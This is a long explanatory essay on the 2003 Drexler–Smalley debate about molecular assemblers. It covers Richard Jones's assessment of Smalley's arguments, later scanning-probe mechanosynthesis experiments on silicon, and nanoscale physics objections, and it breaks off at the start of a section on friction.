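# Richard Jones's assessment of the 2003 Drexler–Smalley debate on molecular assemblers

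## What Drexler and Smalley argued in 2003

The Drexler–Smalley debate was a public dispute over whether molecular assemblers are physically possible. A molecular assembler is a proposed device that builds structures by holding reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bond where its designer wants them to. K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, made the idea famous in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering fullerenes (cage-shaped carbon molecules), thought assemblers could never work. The dispute culminated in four letters between the two men, published in the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* (C&EN) on 1 December 2003 with an introduction by Baum (2003), under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

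The British physicist Richard Jones belonged to neither side. He studies polymers and biological molecules at interfaces, and has worked mostly at the University of Sheffield. He published the book *Soft Machines* in 2004 and has blogged about nanotechnology under the same name since that year (Danaylov, *Richard Jones on Against Transhumanism*, 2016). Jones accepts that nanoscale machines are possible, since living cells are full of them, but he is sceptical of Drexler's route to them, which relies on rigid, diamond-like parts. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), he argued for copying the cell's methods. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (Soft Machines), he concluded that Smalley had not refuted Drexler, and that a central part of Smalley's argument was doubtful because it would also rule out ordinary chemistry. He thought the physics of very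 small machines gave better reasons for doubt.

### Assemblers and why they mattered

In ordinary synthesis, a chemist mixes reactants in a solvent, where heat keeps the molecules moving. They collide at random and bond where their reactive parts happen to meet. In mechanosynthesis, a tool would instead carry one reactant to another on a workpiece and control where they react.

C&EN illustrated this with one of Drexler's designs for adding carbon to a structure. A tool tipped with a vinylidenecarbene, a very reactive carbon fragment, moves up to a strained double bond in the workpiece, and the fragment inserts itself there. The tool twists by 90 degrees, which breaks the weaker half of a double bond (the pi bond), and then pulls until the remaining half (the sigma bond) breaks, leaving the carbon behind. The design existed only on paper, and it is the only specific mechanosynthetic reaction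 in the feature.

Drexler's larger programme, molecular nanotechnology (MNT), would combine many such tools into atomically precise machines and factories. He made the technical case in *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT doctoral thesis, and a far more sweeping popular case in *Engines of Creation*. In Baum's summary, assemblers would build anything without pollution, open up the solar system and bring people something close to immortality. They would also copy themselves, and Drexler warned that replicating assemblers threatened life on Earth. The worst case, in which runaway replicators consume the biosphere, is called "grey goo". He thought the technology was coming anyway, so he wanted society to prepare for it and the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously.

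Smalley had spent a decade pressing for a coordinated national programme of nanoscale research, and in 2000 the US government announced one, the National Nanotechnology Initiative. That same year Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, published a widely noticed essay in *Wired* on the dangers of new technologies, and in 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* depicted the dangers of nanotechnology. Smalley feared that the field would lose public support because of such talk. In a statement for a government report, which Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots* reprints, he called self-replicating nanobots "an impossible, childish fantasy" and urged people not to let them scare the country away from nanotechnology. Drexler replied in 2003 that false claims of impossibility would not calm anyone and would expose researchers to a backlash later.

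### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley's objection predated the 2003 debate. In 1997 he gave a keynote talk at a conference on molecular nanotechnology run by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had cofounded, and afterwards he explained his doubts to Pescovitz in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*. He said that some 10 or 20 atoms matter in a typical reaction and that each can move in three directions. Twenty atoms therefore have 60 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and a builder has to control all of them. Smalley thought a robot finger could not do this alone but could with a catalyst or an enzyme at its tip.

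Smalley set out his full argument in *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001. The subtitle gave "never" as the answer to how soon the world would see Drexler's nanometre-scale robots. The reasoning is in passages that Finney (2001) copied to a mailing list. Atoms move so as to minimise the free energy of their surroundings, which means roughly that they settle into the most stable arrangement available. The electrons that bind one atom to another respond to the position and identity of every atom nearby. An arm that inserts a new atom therefore disturbs the neighbouring atoms and has to control them as well. Smalley supposed that this would take an extra manipulator arm for each neighbour.

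From there he drew two objections. The *fat fingers* problem is that manipulators are made of atoms and so cannot shrink below a certain size. The reaction site is only about a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) across, too small to fit enough fingers around it to control every atom. The *sticky fingers* problem is that the manipulator's atoms will bond to the atom it is carrying, so it often cannot release that atom in the right place.

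Smalley called both problems fundamental and unavoidable. The word "often" in his argument is weak support for that claim, as Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle pointed out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004). They argued that the failure of some reactions does not show that no useful set of reactions works. Their counterexample was the ribosome, the structure in living cells that joins amino acids into proteins in a programmed order and has neither problem. On fat fingers, they replied that many reactions involve only two reactants, one of which can sit on a surface while a single tip carries the other.

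This reply counts molecules, while Smalley's 2001 article counted atoms, five to 15 of them near the reaction site. Counting molecules is fair only if the atoms inside each molecule will go where they should without being held. Most of the chemical argument in 2003 was about whether they would.

### Drexler's open letters

Drexler and seven co-authors published a first rebuttal in 2001. On 16 April 2003, Drexler followed with an open letter accusing Smalley of misrepresenting his work. C&EN later printed it as the first of the four letters.

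Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a machine nobody had proposed. Since 1981 he had written about guiding chemical synthesis by positioning reactive molecules, and he had never suggested picking up individual atoms with many fingers. Proposed assemblers, "like enzymes and ribosomes", neither had nor needed such fingers. He asked Smalley to help correct the record and suggested backing calls for an independent scientific review. He closed by quoting Smalley's own remark that a scientist who calls something impossible is probably wrong.

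Smalley promised an answer within weeks. None had come by 2 July, and Drexler (2003) wrote again in *Toward closure*, now claiming that Smalley had changed sides twice. Smalley had told the US Senate in 1999 that people would learn to build "one atom at a time", had written in 2001 that putting every atom in its place would take magic fingers, and was again praising construction one atom at a time in March 2003. This charge of inconsistency is fairly weak, because Smalley's statement for the government report praised building in nature's way, one atom at a time, and dismissed nanobots a paragraph later. He seems to have meant that chemistry, but not robots, can reach atomic precision.

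In the July letter, Drexler clarified that his goal was to control where each atom ends up in the product, as ordinary chemical synthesis does, and that this does not require gripping all the neighbouring atoms along the way.

### Smalley's dilemma about enzymes and water

Smalley's reply, the second letter in C&EN, began warmly, with an apology for any offence and an acknowledgement that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his interest in nanotechnology. He then took Drexler's disavowal of fingers as a concession and extended the objection to larger building blocks. He argued that these would require even more fingers than single atoms do, because each of the several atoms in a reactive molecule must be controlled during the reaction.

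Smalley wrote that, according to Drexler's open letter, an assembler without fingers would use something "like enzymes and ribosomes". But Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes only in that neither uses fingers. This misreading led to Smalley's strongest passage, which poses a dilemma.

Smalley agreed that an assembler using enzymes could do precise chemistry. But it would need a supply of enzymes, perhaps from a living cell inside the nanobot, along with liquid water and nutrients. It would also have to select the right enzyme, hold it correctly and detect when it was damaged. Smalley argued that enzymes work only in water, so the machine could make nothing chemically unstable in water. He added that biology cannot produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium, and that a machine limited to biology's chemistry would never build a laser or a fast computer memory.

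If the assembler instead works without water, Drexler had to explain a chemistry that, in Smalley's words, "has eluded us for centuries". In a cell, water dissolves ions, forms hydrogen bonds, and helps proteins fold and membranes form by repelling the oily parts of molecules. Smalley asked what liquid would replace it, or whether Drexler really expected enzyme-like chemistry from dry surfaces in a vacuum.

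### Machine-phase chemistry

Drexler chose the dry option and described a factory in the third letter. His nanofactories would contain "no enzymes, no living cells" and no roaming swarms of replicating nanobots. Computers would direct them, conveyors would carry the parts, and positioning devices of various sizes would join small parts into larger ones. This design differed considerably from the self-replicating nanobot that Smalley was attacking, although Drexler himself had described replicating assemblers in *Engines of Creation*. Bueno, in *The Drexler-Smalley Debate on Nanotechnology*, finds that the two men even had different conceptions of an assembler.

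Drexler called the chemistry at the smallest scale "machine-phase". Conveyors and positioners bring the reactants together, and the position of the tool determines which site reacts. Chemical groups fixed beside the reactive ones would replace the effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Holding two reactants in the best alignment also speeds up the reaction, because they collide at the frequency of molecular vibrations, more than a trillion times a second. Keeping other reactants apart prevents most side reactions. For well-chosen reactants, Drexler expected about a million steps a second, with the reliability of a computer's switches.

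He then argued that stickiness helps, because it keeps each molecule's atoms bonded to their neighbours as two molecules come together, so nothing else needs to hold them. If a particular arrangement gives the wrong product, the designer chooses different reactants, positions or neighbouring groups, or a different target.

This is a direct answer to the fat fingers objection, and I think a good one as far as it goes.

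In his letter, Drexler did not name a particular reaction or give Smalley the working chemistry he had asked for. He pointed to the wide range of things chemists already make, including metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes, and referred Smalley to *Nanosystems*, whose analysis he said had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny". Jones (2011), however, wrote in *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?* that scientists had largely not examined the details of Drexler's technical work.

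Drexler also outlined how researchers could develop the technology. They would use self-assembly, and perhaps scanning probes, to build molecular machines that work in solution. Those machines would give them limited control over position, which they would use to build better machines. He warned that failing to develop the technology would amount to unilateral disarmament, and ended by inviting Smalley to join the call for a systems engineering effort, with an independent scientific review as its first step.

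### The hyperspace argument

Smalley's last letter was angry. He wrote that Drexler had "walked out of the room" where they might have talked about real chemistry and had gone back to his mechanical world. The letter's scientific argument is the one from 1997, without the references to fingers. Smalley argued that pushing two molecules together along a few degrees of freedom can't produce a precise reaction, just as pushing a boy and a girl together can't make them fall in love. The reactants have to follow a particular path, the reaction coordinate, through a "many-dimensional hyperspace".

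The hyperspace is the space of all possible arrangements of the atoms. One atom's position takes three numbers to describe, so an arrangement of 20 atoms takes 60, and each arrangement is a point in a space of 60 dimensions. A reaction is a path from one point to another. A rigid tool can move in three directions and turn about three axes, so its operator has six numbers to adjust. Smalley claimed that six controls are too few to steer the system along the right path, and that a robot arm would produce some reaction, but usually the wrong one.

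Smalley thought "something very much like an enzyme" could steer the reaction, with a large group of atoms arranged around the reactants to activate them and ease them together. He argued that this would again require a liquid, which had to be water for the enzymes known to science. He did not address Drexler's suggestion that fixed chemical groups beside the reactants could also steer the reaction.

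Smalley answered Drexler's advice to change the conditions or the target by saying that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of workable reactions would be anything but "a very, very short list". This claim is much weaker than "never", and experiments can test it. A short list also wouldn't obviously rule out assemblers. The ribosome makes every protein in the body by repeating one kind of bond, though Smalley could fairly have replied that it makes only proteins and works in water. Smalley also took Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as an implicit admission that the idea could not work, which the argument did not justify.

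At the end of his letter, Smalley told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 school students near Houston. Of the 30 best essays they had written for his visit, nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried.

### What the letters left out

Drexler and Smalley did not mention friction or viscosity in their four letters. Only Drexler mentioned heat, twice in passing in the third letter. He wrote that biological machines work despite thermal motion, and that in machine-phase chemistry conveyors do the job that thermal motion does in a solvent. Neither man discussed how heat would affect the machine itself.

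Yet Drexler's proposal depends on it. A positioner has to hold a molecule in place with atomic precision while heat shakes every part of the device, and the conveyors must not seize up. Drexler told Smalley that parts a million times smaller would run a million times as fast, and that a factory's output per unit of mass would rise by the same factor. This assumes that parts that small can run freely. Drexler did mention error rates and noise margins, and referred readers to *Nanosystems* for the details. Smalley, who saw the central problem as "primarily chemistry", never asked how the machinery would run.

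## Jones's case against Smalley's chemical argument

Jones discussed the debate in two blog posts in late summer 2004, about nine months after C&EN printed the letters. The first, on Soft Machines, responded to an article on the website Betterhumans that had put his views close to Drexler's. This puzzled him because many readers, including Drexler, had taken his recent Physics World article as an attack. Jones placed himself nearer to the chemist George Whitesides, a well-known sceptic about molecular nanotechnology, but told his fellow sceptics that Smalley had not delivered the decisive refutation they were hoping for.

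That week, an old friend who taught a second-year nanotechnology class at the University of Pennsylvania told Jones she had asked her students to study the debate and decide who had won. An overwhelming majority chose Drexler. The vote can't settle whether assemblers would work, but Jones took it as a sign that Smalley had failed to persuade educated people. He also warned Drexler's supporters that rational grounds for scepticism remained, because the best way to make synthetic nanoscale machines was still undecided.

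The second post, *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?*, dates from early September 2004. It comes directly after Jones's account of that year's British Association science meeting on the Soft Machines archive page that opens with *If biology is so smart*, and a comment under the post links to a then-recent news item from issue 36 of C&EN for 2004.

### The energy landscape

Jones challenged Smalley's hyperspace argument, the claim that a robot arm has too few controls to steer dozens of atoms along the right path. He asked what steers the atoms in an ordinary flask, which has no robot arms. A chemist puts in the reactants, heats them, and often gets a respectable yield of the intended product along with some by-products.

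Jones answered with the energy landscape, which gives every possible arrangement of the atoms a height equal to its energy. If only two coordinates could vary, the landscape would be a relief map. With 20 atoms it has 60 coordinates instead of two, but the same kinds of features. The reactants sit at the bottom of a deep basin, a free energy minimum, and the products sit at the bottom of another. A valley leads out of the first basin, climbs to a pass and drops into the second. The top of the pass is a saddle point, the highest point on the route but the lowest on the ridge, and chemists call the arrangement of atoms there the transition state. A few side valleys lead to by-products.

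Heat jostles the atoms, and they cross the pass when they happen to gather enough energy. The chance of gathering an energy E falls off as exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, kT is 0.0259 electronvolts (eV). If a side path runs over a pass 0.5 eV higher than the main one, the atoms will take it about exp(−0.5/0.0259) times as often, or 4 times in a billion. A thousand such side paths would together account for about four crossings in a million, so the size of the space alone would rarely send the atoms down a side path.

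Textbooks can plot the energy of a reaction along a single line because they assume that only the easiest path matters, which Jones described as the one along the valley and over the pass. He wrote that this assumption is almost always correct.

Jones then compared reactions in a flask with Drexler's scheme. Fixing one reactant to a surface removes the six degrees of freedom it has for moving and turning as a whole, and holding the other on a tool removes most of its freedom too. Jones thought this made the chemistry easier, especially because surfaces tend to catalyse reactions. He concluded that if too many dimensions prevented a robot arm from carrying out a reaction, they would also prevent the reaction in a flask, so Smalley's reasoning would make conventional chemistry impossible.

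This is a very good argument against Smalley's counting of dimensions, but it is weaker as a defence of assemblers because it depends on how much higher the energy barrier is for the side reaction than for the main one. If the difference is only 0.1 eV, the side reaction happens about 2% as often as the main one. A chemist can tolerate that and purify the product afterwards, but a machine adding a thousand pieces to one structure can't. At 98% success per step, it would add all thousand without an error about twice in a billion attempts.

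Jones limited his claim to "a sensible starting point and a sensible desired product", and he agreed with Drexler that a designer facing an awkward path must change the conditions or the target. Experiments would have to determine how many sensible choices exist.

### Two molecules on copper

Jones called experiment the real test, and he chose one that used a scanning tunnelling microscope, whose sharp tip can image and move single atoms and molecules on a surface. *Inducing All Steps of a Chemical Reaction with the Scanning Tunneling Microscope* (Hla, Bartels and colleagues, 2000) describes making one molecule of biphenyl from two of iodobenzene. Jones gives the year as 2001, but Physical Review Letters published the paper on 25 September 2000, a year before Smalley's article in Scientific American.

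Iodobenzene is a ring of six carbon atoms with five hydrogen atoms and one iodine atom attached. Chemists normally turn it into biphenyl with heat and a copper catalyst, as Scientific American's *The Ultimate Ullman Reaction* explains. The Berlin team carried out the reaction one step at a time, using individual molecules on a copper surface. Electrons from the tip split off the iodine atoms, leaving two phenyls, each a carbon ring with five hydrogens. The team then used the tip to push the phenyls together, and more electrons made them bond.

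Two phenyls contain 22 atoms, which have 66 degrees of freedom by Smalley's way of counting. The operator could only move the tip in three directions and inject electrons, yet biphenyl still formed. Jones suspected that Smalley's argument would lead one to call exactly this sort of reaction impossible.

Jones cautioned that the team worked at 20 K, presumably to stop Brownian motion from moving the molecules. He also cautioned that bringing the phenyls together was not enough to join them, since the tip also had to inject and withdraw electrons.

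Later calculations support both caveats. *Molecular Pawns on a Surface Chessboard* (2026) gives a barrier of 0.09 eV for diffusion on copper and 0.38 eV for joining two phenyls. At 20 K, kT is 0.0017 eV. Assuming ten trillion attempts a second, a typical rate for atomic vibrations, a phenyl would hop to a new site about once in 150 years, and two neighbouring phenyls would in practice never join. At room temperature they would join in under a microsecond. The cold therefore held the molecules still but also removed the heat that carries an ordinary reaction over its energy barrier, so the electrons had to supply that energy.

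The electrons are the more awkward caveat for Drexler, because in his scheme the tool's motion is supposed to drive the bonding. The copper also helped. According to *Atomic-scale manipulation and in situ characterization with scanning tunneling microscopy* (2019), the two molecules lay against a step edge, a ledge in the crystal surface. The ledge limited where they could go. Smalley might have called the copper the large group of helper atoms that he thought a precise reaction needed. That would have been reasonable, although a copper ledge is far cruder than an enzyme and needs no liquid.

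### Whether Jones read Smalley fairly

Jones paraphrases Smalley as saying that a robot arm cannot guide a reaction along the correct path. In the last letter Baum printed, Smalley made the slightly more careful claim that a push would usually send the molecules along a different path and cause the wrong reaction.

Jones's paraphrase leaves room for this, since it refers to the *correct* path and his landscape has side valleys. He is right that atoms almost never climb a nearby mountain, but Smalley's complaint makes most sense for side passes about as low as the main one. The landscape argument gives no general reason to expect atoms to avoid those passes.

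Jones's post also doesn't answer Smalley's fallback claim that only a "very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Chemists have spent generations learning which reactions work in flasks, but in 2004 they had no such catalogue for reactions driven by a tool, and the success of ordinary chemistry doesn't supply one. The biphenyl experiment refutes a claim that a few controls can never steer many atoms, but it adds only one reaction to the list.

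### Enzymes without water

Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought Jones had been too kind to Smalley. He had already contributed to the readers' letters on the debate that C&EN printed in January 2004 as *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). Commenting under Jones's second post on Soft Machines, he attacked Smalley's premise that enzymes work only in water. Researchers had by then studied enzymes in water-free conditions for two decades, and Phoenix cited Alexander Klibanov, an expert in that field, for the finding that some enzymes work better without water.

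Phoenix then recast the hyperspace argument as a walk across a swamp, in which pools of mud represent unwanted reactions. On Smalley's view, the pools overlap, so a robot that can only walk in a straight line will end up in one, while an enzyme gets across because water supplies the extra twists and turns. Phoenix replied that if enzymes can work without water, the twists may be unnecessary too. He also thought Drexler had "drained the swamp" by working on stiff surfaces. A floppy molecule can flip into a wrong shape fairly easily, but an atom in a stiff solid has to break or rearrange bonds to end up in the wrong place, which takes more energy.

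The point about water seriously weakens Smalley's dilemma, because a machine that used enzymes would not be limited to products that survive in water. It helps Drexler less, since his factories contained no enzymes. Klibanov's enzymes also worked mainly in organic solvents, which are still liquids, so they don't show that similar chemistry works in a vacuum. Drexler's vacuum chemistry also depends on stiff surfaces staying in place while a tool adds and removes atoms.

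### Moriarty on surfaces

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who manipulates single molecules with scanning probes, doubted that they would. His view of Smalley's argument was much like Jones's. In an interview quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he said that Smalley had raised some important criticisms but had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", and that Smalley's objections to its physical chemistry were flawed.

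Moriarty's own objection starts from how atoms behave at the surface of a crystal. An atom inside silicon or diamond has four bonds to its neighbours. An atom at the surface has fewer neighbours, which leaves it with unused, reactive "dangling" bonds. Surface atoms often shift and pair up to form new bonds, which physicists call reconstruction. So after a tool removes one atom, the others may move before it takes the next.

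In comments under Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, Moriarty praised Drexler for choosing diamond capped with hydrogen, one of the few surfaces that avoid the problem. The hydrogen uses up the spare bonds, and the carbon atoms keep their regular positions. But he expected similar difficulties in every other system, and he rejected Phoenix's suggestion that the choice of chemistry matters little for many applications. In Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*, Jones thanked Moriarty for "forcibly reminding us how subtle and complex surface physics can be".

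In *Nanotechnology*, Moriarty (2005) called computer-controlled chemistry on single atoms and molecules a "demonstrably valid concept". He found that *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for each material, which he compared to a computer's machine language. He thought researchers could develop this chemistry only for a narrow, carefully chosen set of materials.

Moriarty's argument also leads to a short list of materials, but it gives a reason for the limit. Smalley thought a short list would rule out assemblers, while Moriarty thought a narrow set of materials might still be workable. He objected to the claim that an assembler could make virtually anything, which he called fundamentally flawed.

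He also complained that nobody had carried out even the most basic reaction in *Nanosystems*, the mechanical removal of a single hydrogen atom, so he won funding to try such experiments himself. His group started with diamond, but after ten months it had only a few poorly resolved images of the surface. It then switched to silicon and got better results.

### Mechanically driven reactions on silicon

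The later progress has also been with silicon. *Atomic White-Out (2017)* describes an early step at 4.5 K. The experimenters picked up a single hydrogen atom on a probe tip and pressed it against a silicon atom that had a dangling bond, and the two atoms bonded.

An ordinary STM tip is a poor tool for this work because its user rarely knows how the atoms at its end are arranged. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, got around this problem by reversing the roles of probe and sample. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025) scattered tall molecules on a silicon wafer and lowered a silicon probe with a flat, crystalline end over them. Each molecule acts both as a sharp tip that images the probe and as the tool that works on the probe's flat end. Drexler's allies Freitas and Merkle are among the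 co-authors.

The tool molecule has a rigid cage with three legs that bond to the wafer. A germanium atom on top of the cage carries a pair of carbon atoms, capped with iodine. A voltage removes the iodine and exposes a reactive carbon end. The experimenters then set the voltage to zero, line the carbon up with a chosen hydrogen atom on the probe, and push the two together. If nothing happens, they try again, going 50 trillionths of a metre deeper each time. At 4.4 K, this removed the single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials.

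The team's calculations show how pushing with the tool can replace heat. When the tool is some way off, the hydrogen faces a barrier of about 1.2 eV, which it could never cross at that temperature. As the tool comes closer, the barrier shrinks and then vanishes, and the hydrogen moves to the carbon, lowering the energy by about 2 eV. Jones had described atoms moving across a fixed energy landscape, but here the tool changes the landscape. His caveat about electrons does not apply, because no current flows during the reaction. The reaction is also the step Moriarty had complained was missing, although it took place on silicon rather than diamond.

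Adding atoms is harder because the tool has to release them, which is Smalley's sticky fingers problem. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, tested this with the same tool. They removed two hydrogen atoms from a hydrogen-covered silicon surface to create a reactive site. The tool's carbon pair bonded to the silicon there, and the experimenters pulled the tool back. Either the germanium–carbon bond or the silicon–carbon bond then had to break. The calculated strengths differ by only about 1%, with the germanium bond slightly stronger, so there was no obvious reason to expect the tool to release the carbon. Yet it left the pair in the intended position 93% of the time. The team built an X-shaped pattern from nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, and also lengthened some pairs into four-carbon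 chains.

On bare silicon the same tool did much worse. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) found that a simple push and pull deposited carbon only 54% of the time. In many of the other cases the tool pulled out a silicon atom, which looks very like what Smalley had predicted.

The remedy was to change the conditions, as Drexler had recommended. Covering the surface with hydrogen and preparing the site favour adding carbon. To favour removing silicon, Blue and colleagues shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with a carbon atom, which binds the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool removed silicon every time.

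| Operation | Source | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom | Barrera and colleagues | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 184 of 197 |
| Place a second pair beside it | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 71 of 73 |
| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 45 of 49 |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | Cowie and colleagues | 4 K | 27 of 32 |
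| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | Blue and colleagues | 4 K | 107 of 197 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | Blue and colleagues | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

The surface problem that worried Moriarty also occurred. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms around the gaps spontaneously rearranged into a new pair. With the redesigned tool, a push sometimes knocked loose a second silicon atom, which the team had to remove with another push. They still removed about ten silicon atoms in sequence, in an L shape, at 77 K.

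These success rates are high for single operations but low for manufacturing. Multiplying the four rates from Cowie and colleagues gives about a 70% chance of completing their eight-carbon pattern without a mistake. At 93% per step, a hundred-step build would be free of errors about once in a thousand tries, unless the operator could repair them. Drexler had expected reliability like that of a computer's switches. CBN has a commercial stake in the results, as it hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing and has filed patents on the work.

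These experiments have so far shown only a few reactions. A tool can take hydrogen or silicon atoms off a silicon surface, put hydrogen or carbon pairs on it, and lengthen a carbon chain. For most of these reactions, Smalley was wrong to expect that a push would usually give the wrong reaction. But no experiment built diamond, and all took place at 77 K or below, about 200 degrees colder than the room temperature at which Jones expected Drexler's machines to have trouble.

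## The nanoscale physics Jones thought decisive

Jones set out his reasons for doubt in his Physics World article of August 2004, which he adapted from the last chapter of *Soft Machines*. He began with a widely circulated picture of a tiny submarine clearing a blocked vein with cutters and vacuum cleaners. He argued that it looks absurd to a scientist because it assumes engineers can simply shrink an ordinary machine. At the nanoscale, viscosity dominates motion through a fluid, heat shakes everything constantly, and surfaces stick to each other.

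### Viscosity, heat and surfaces

The Reynolds number compares inertia with viscosity in a flow:

Re = ρvL/η

Here ρ is the fluid's density, η its viscosity, v the object's speed and L its size. For an object 100 nanometres across moving through water at one micrometre per second, Re = (1000 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁷)/10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, compared with around a million for a human swimmer. At 10⁻⁷, momentum has almost no effect. If the object's engine stopped, the object would coast for less than a hundred-thousandth of the width of an atom.

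Brownian motion would also make steering hopeless. Water molecules hit the object from all sides, but slightly unevenly. At room temperature, they would typically move it about three micrometres along any one axis in a second, three times as far as its engine would take it. Jones added that its internal parts would flex at random too.

The third factor is the attraction between nearby surfaces. It grows with their area, while weight and inertia grow with volume, and shrinking a part's dimensions a thousandfold increases its ratio of surface area to volume a thousandfold. Jones expected the submarine to stick to the first surface it met. He also warned that the moving parts of very small silicon devices might stick together and seize up.

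Jones worried about finished parts clinging to each other across their whole area of contact, which could stop a machine even if its tools released every atom perfectly. This differs from Smalley's sticky fingers problem, which concerned a tool and the single atom bonded to it.

Jones limited his claim about the three factors to ambient temperatures and the presence of water. Drexler's factories would run in a vacuum, which has no viscosity and no water molecules to hit the parts. But the parts would still vibrate with heat and attract each other, so Jones's case against the factories rests on those two effects. Viscosity matters mainly for devices inside the body.

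### Drexler's complaint

Drexler sent Jones an irritated email about the article and then wrote to Physics World. Jones summarised three complaints from the email: that Drexler was not responsible for artists' silly pictures, that Jones had not studied Drexler's analysis of friction, and that Jones had not proved that biology is close to optimal at the nanoscale.

Jones had some sympathy for Drexler over the picture, though he later pointed out that the Foresight Institute had the same image on its website. He still thought the criticism fair, because Drexler had written in the preface to *Nanosystems* that molecular manufacturing "applies the principles of mechanical engineering to chemistry".

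Jones reprinted Drexler's letter and his own reply in *The future of nanotechnology; Drexler and Jones exchange letters*. Drexler wrote that a molecular engineer who ignored heat or surface forces would be like an aircraft designer who ignored gravity or air. He said he had covered them in chapters 3, 5 and 10 of *Nanosystems*. The book's contents list supports this. Chapter 5 deals with how heat stretches and bends rods, chapter 7 with how moving parts lose energy, and chapter 10 with bearings and gears.

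Jones replied that nobody who had read the book could think Drexler was unaware of these problems, and that he had not meant to suggest that he was. He objected instead that Drexler tried to engineer around them, while cells exploit them.

Jones explicitly denied that Drexler had overlooked the physics, but accused him of underestimating the difficulties. It is reasonable to infer that Jones thought Smalley had overlooked it, since he faulted Smalley's chemistry and based his own scepticism on heat and surface forces, which Smalley's letters had left out. But Jones does not say so in the article, the letters or his post on whether Smalley had won.

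Jones conceded much more in December 2004, in a statement of his position on his blog, Soft Machines. He found no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* that would quickly invalidate it, and no obvious breach of physical law. He thought Drexler had made plausible estimates with the best tools of 1992, but that some needed revising and many vital components were still "black boxes" without a detailed design. In the comments, Jones wrote that the strongest thing a scientist could say against the scheme was that it would be much harder than some of its supporters claimed.

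### How precise the parts must be

In the article, Jones predicted that thermal shaking would make close tolerances very difficult to achieve. In a 2004 online exchange with Chris Phoenix, he said his department's workshop could easily machine a one-inch piece to within a ten-thousandth of an inch, a precision engineers had reached by the mid-19th century. The same proportion of a 10-nanometre part is 0.001 nanometres, less than a hundredth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond (about 0.15 nanometres). Jones called that tolerance "a tall order".

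Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, uses the standard classical formula for a part's typical thermal displacement, which is the square root of the ratio of kT to the part's stiffness. The table applies this formula to diamond at 300 K. The values are illustrations and do not come from Jones or Phoenix.

| Diamond part | Stiffness | Typical displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Solid cube, 10 nm on each side, changing length | 10,000 N/m | 0.006 Å |
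| Bar, 10 nm long and 1 nm square, changing length | 100 N/m | 0.06 Å |
| The same bar, held at one end, bending sideways | 0.25 N/m | 1.3 Å |

The cube meets Jones's standard, but the bar misses it by a factor of six. For a rod of the bar's size, Freitas gives a slightly larger displacement, about 0.1 ångström. Bending would move the bar's free end back and forth much farther, by nearly the distance between two carbon atoms. Doubling the bar's thickness would cut this movement to a quarter, so a designer can gain precision by making the bar larger.

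Phoenix called the 0.01 ångström standard a red herring. He argued that nanoscale parts can flex without wearing out, so a designer could make an axle slightly too big for its sleeve and let the sleeve stretch to fit.

This is a fair reply to the workshop analogy. Much of a machinist's concern is with variation between copies of a part, and atomically precise copies would all have the same atoms in the same places. The remaining variation would come from thermal movement, which is small in a thick diamond part. Jones's comparison doesn't show that a nanoscale gear needs the same relative precision as a steel one.

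Jones also accepted that chapter 5 of *Nanosystems* was a sound basis for calculating thermal movement, but he complained that nobody had done the calculations for a sufficiently complex machine. Drexler's best example was a robot arm, which Jones thought absurdly simple compared with a car engine because the arm had no interlocking parts. When a reader asked whether a simulated gearbox at room temperature would persuade him, Jones said it was just the sort of thing he had in mind. He also suggested finding out how small a watch escapement could be.

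In *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, Rintamaki (2024) worked through chapter 5 of Drexler's *Nanosystems* and sided with Drexler on this point. He thought the book had already dealt rigorously with the objections about positional uncertainty that Jones raised in *Soft Machines*, and he worried about friction instead.

### Friction between clean surfaces

Drexler claimed in *Nanosystems* that dry, atomically precise bearings could have low friction while moving, negligible static friction (the resistance to starting) and negligible wear. The Foresight Institute's *Towards frictionless nanomachines* quotes the passage.

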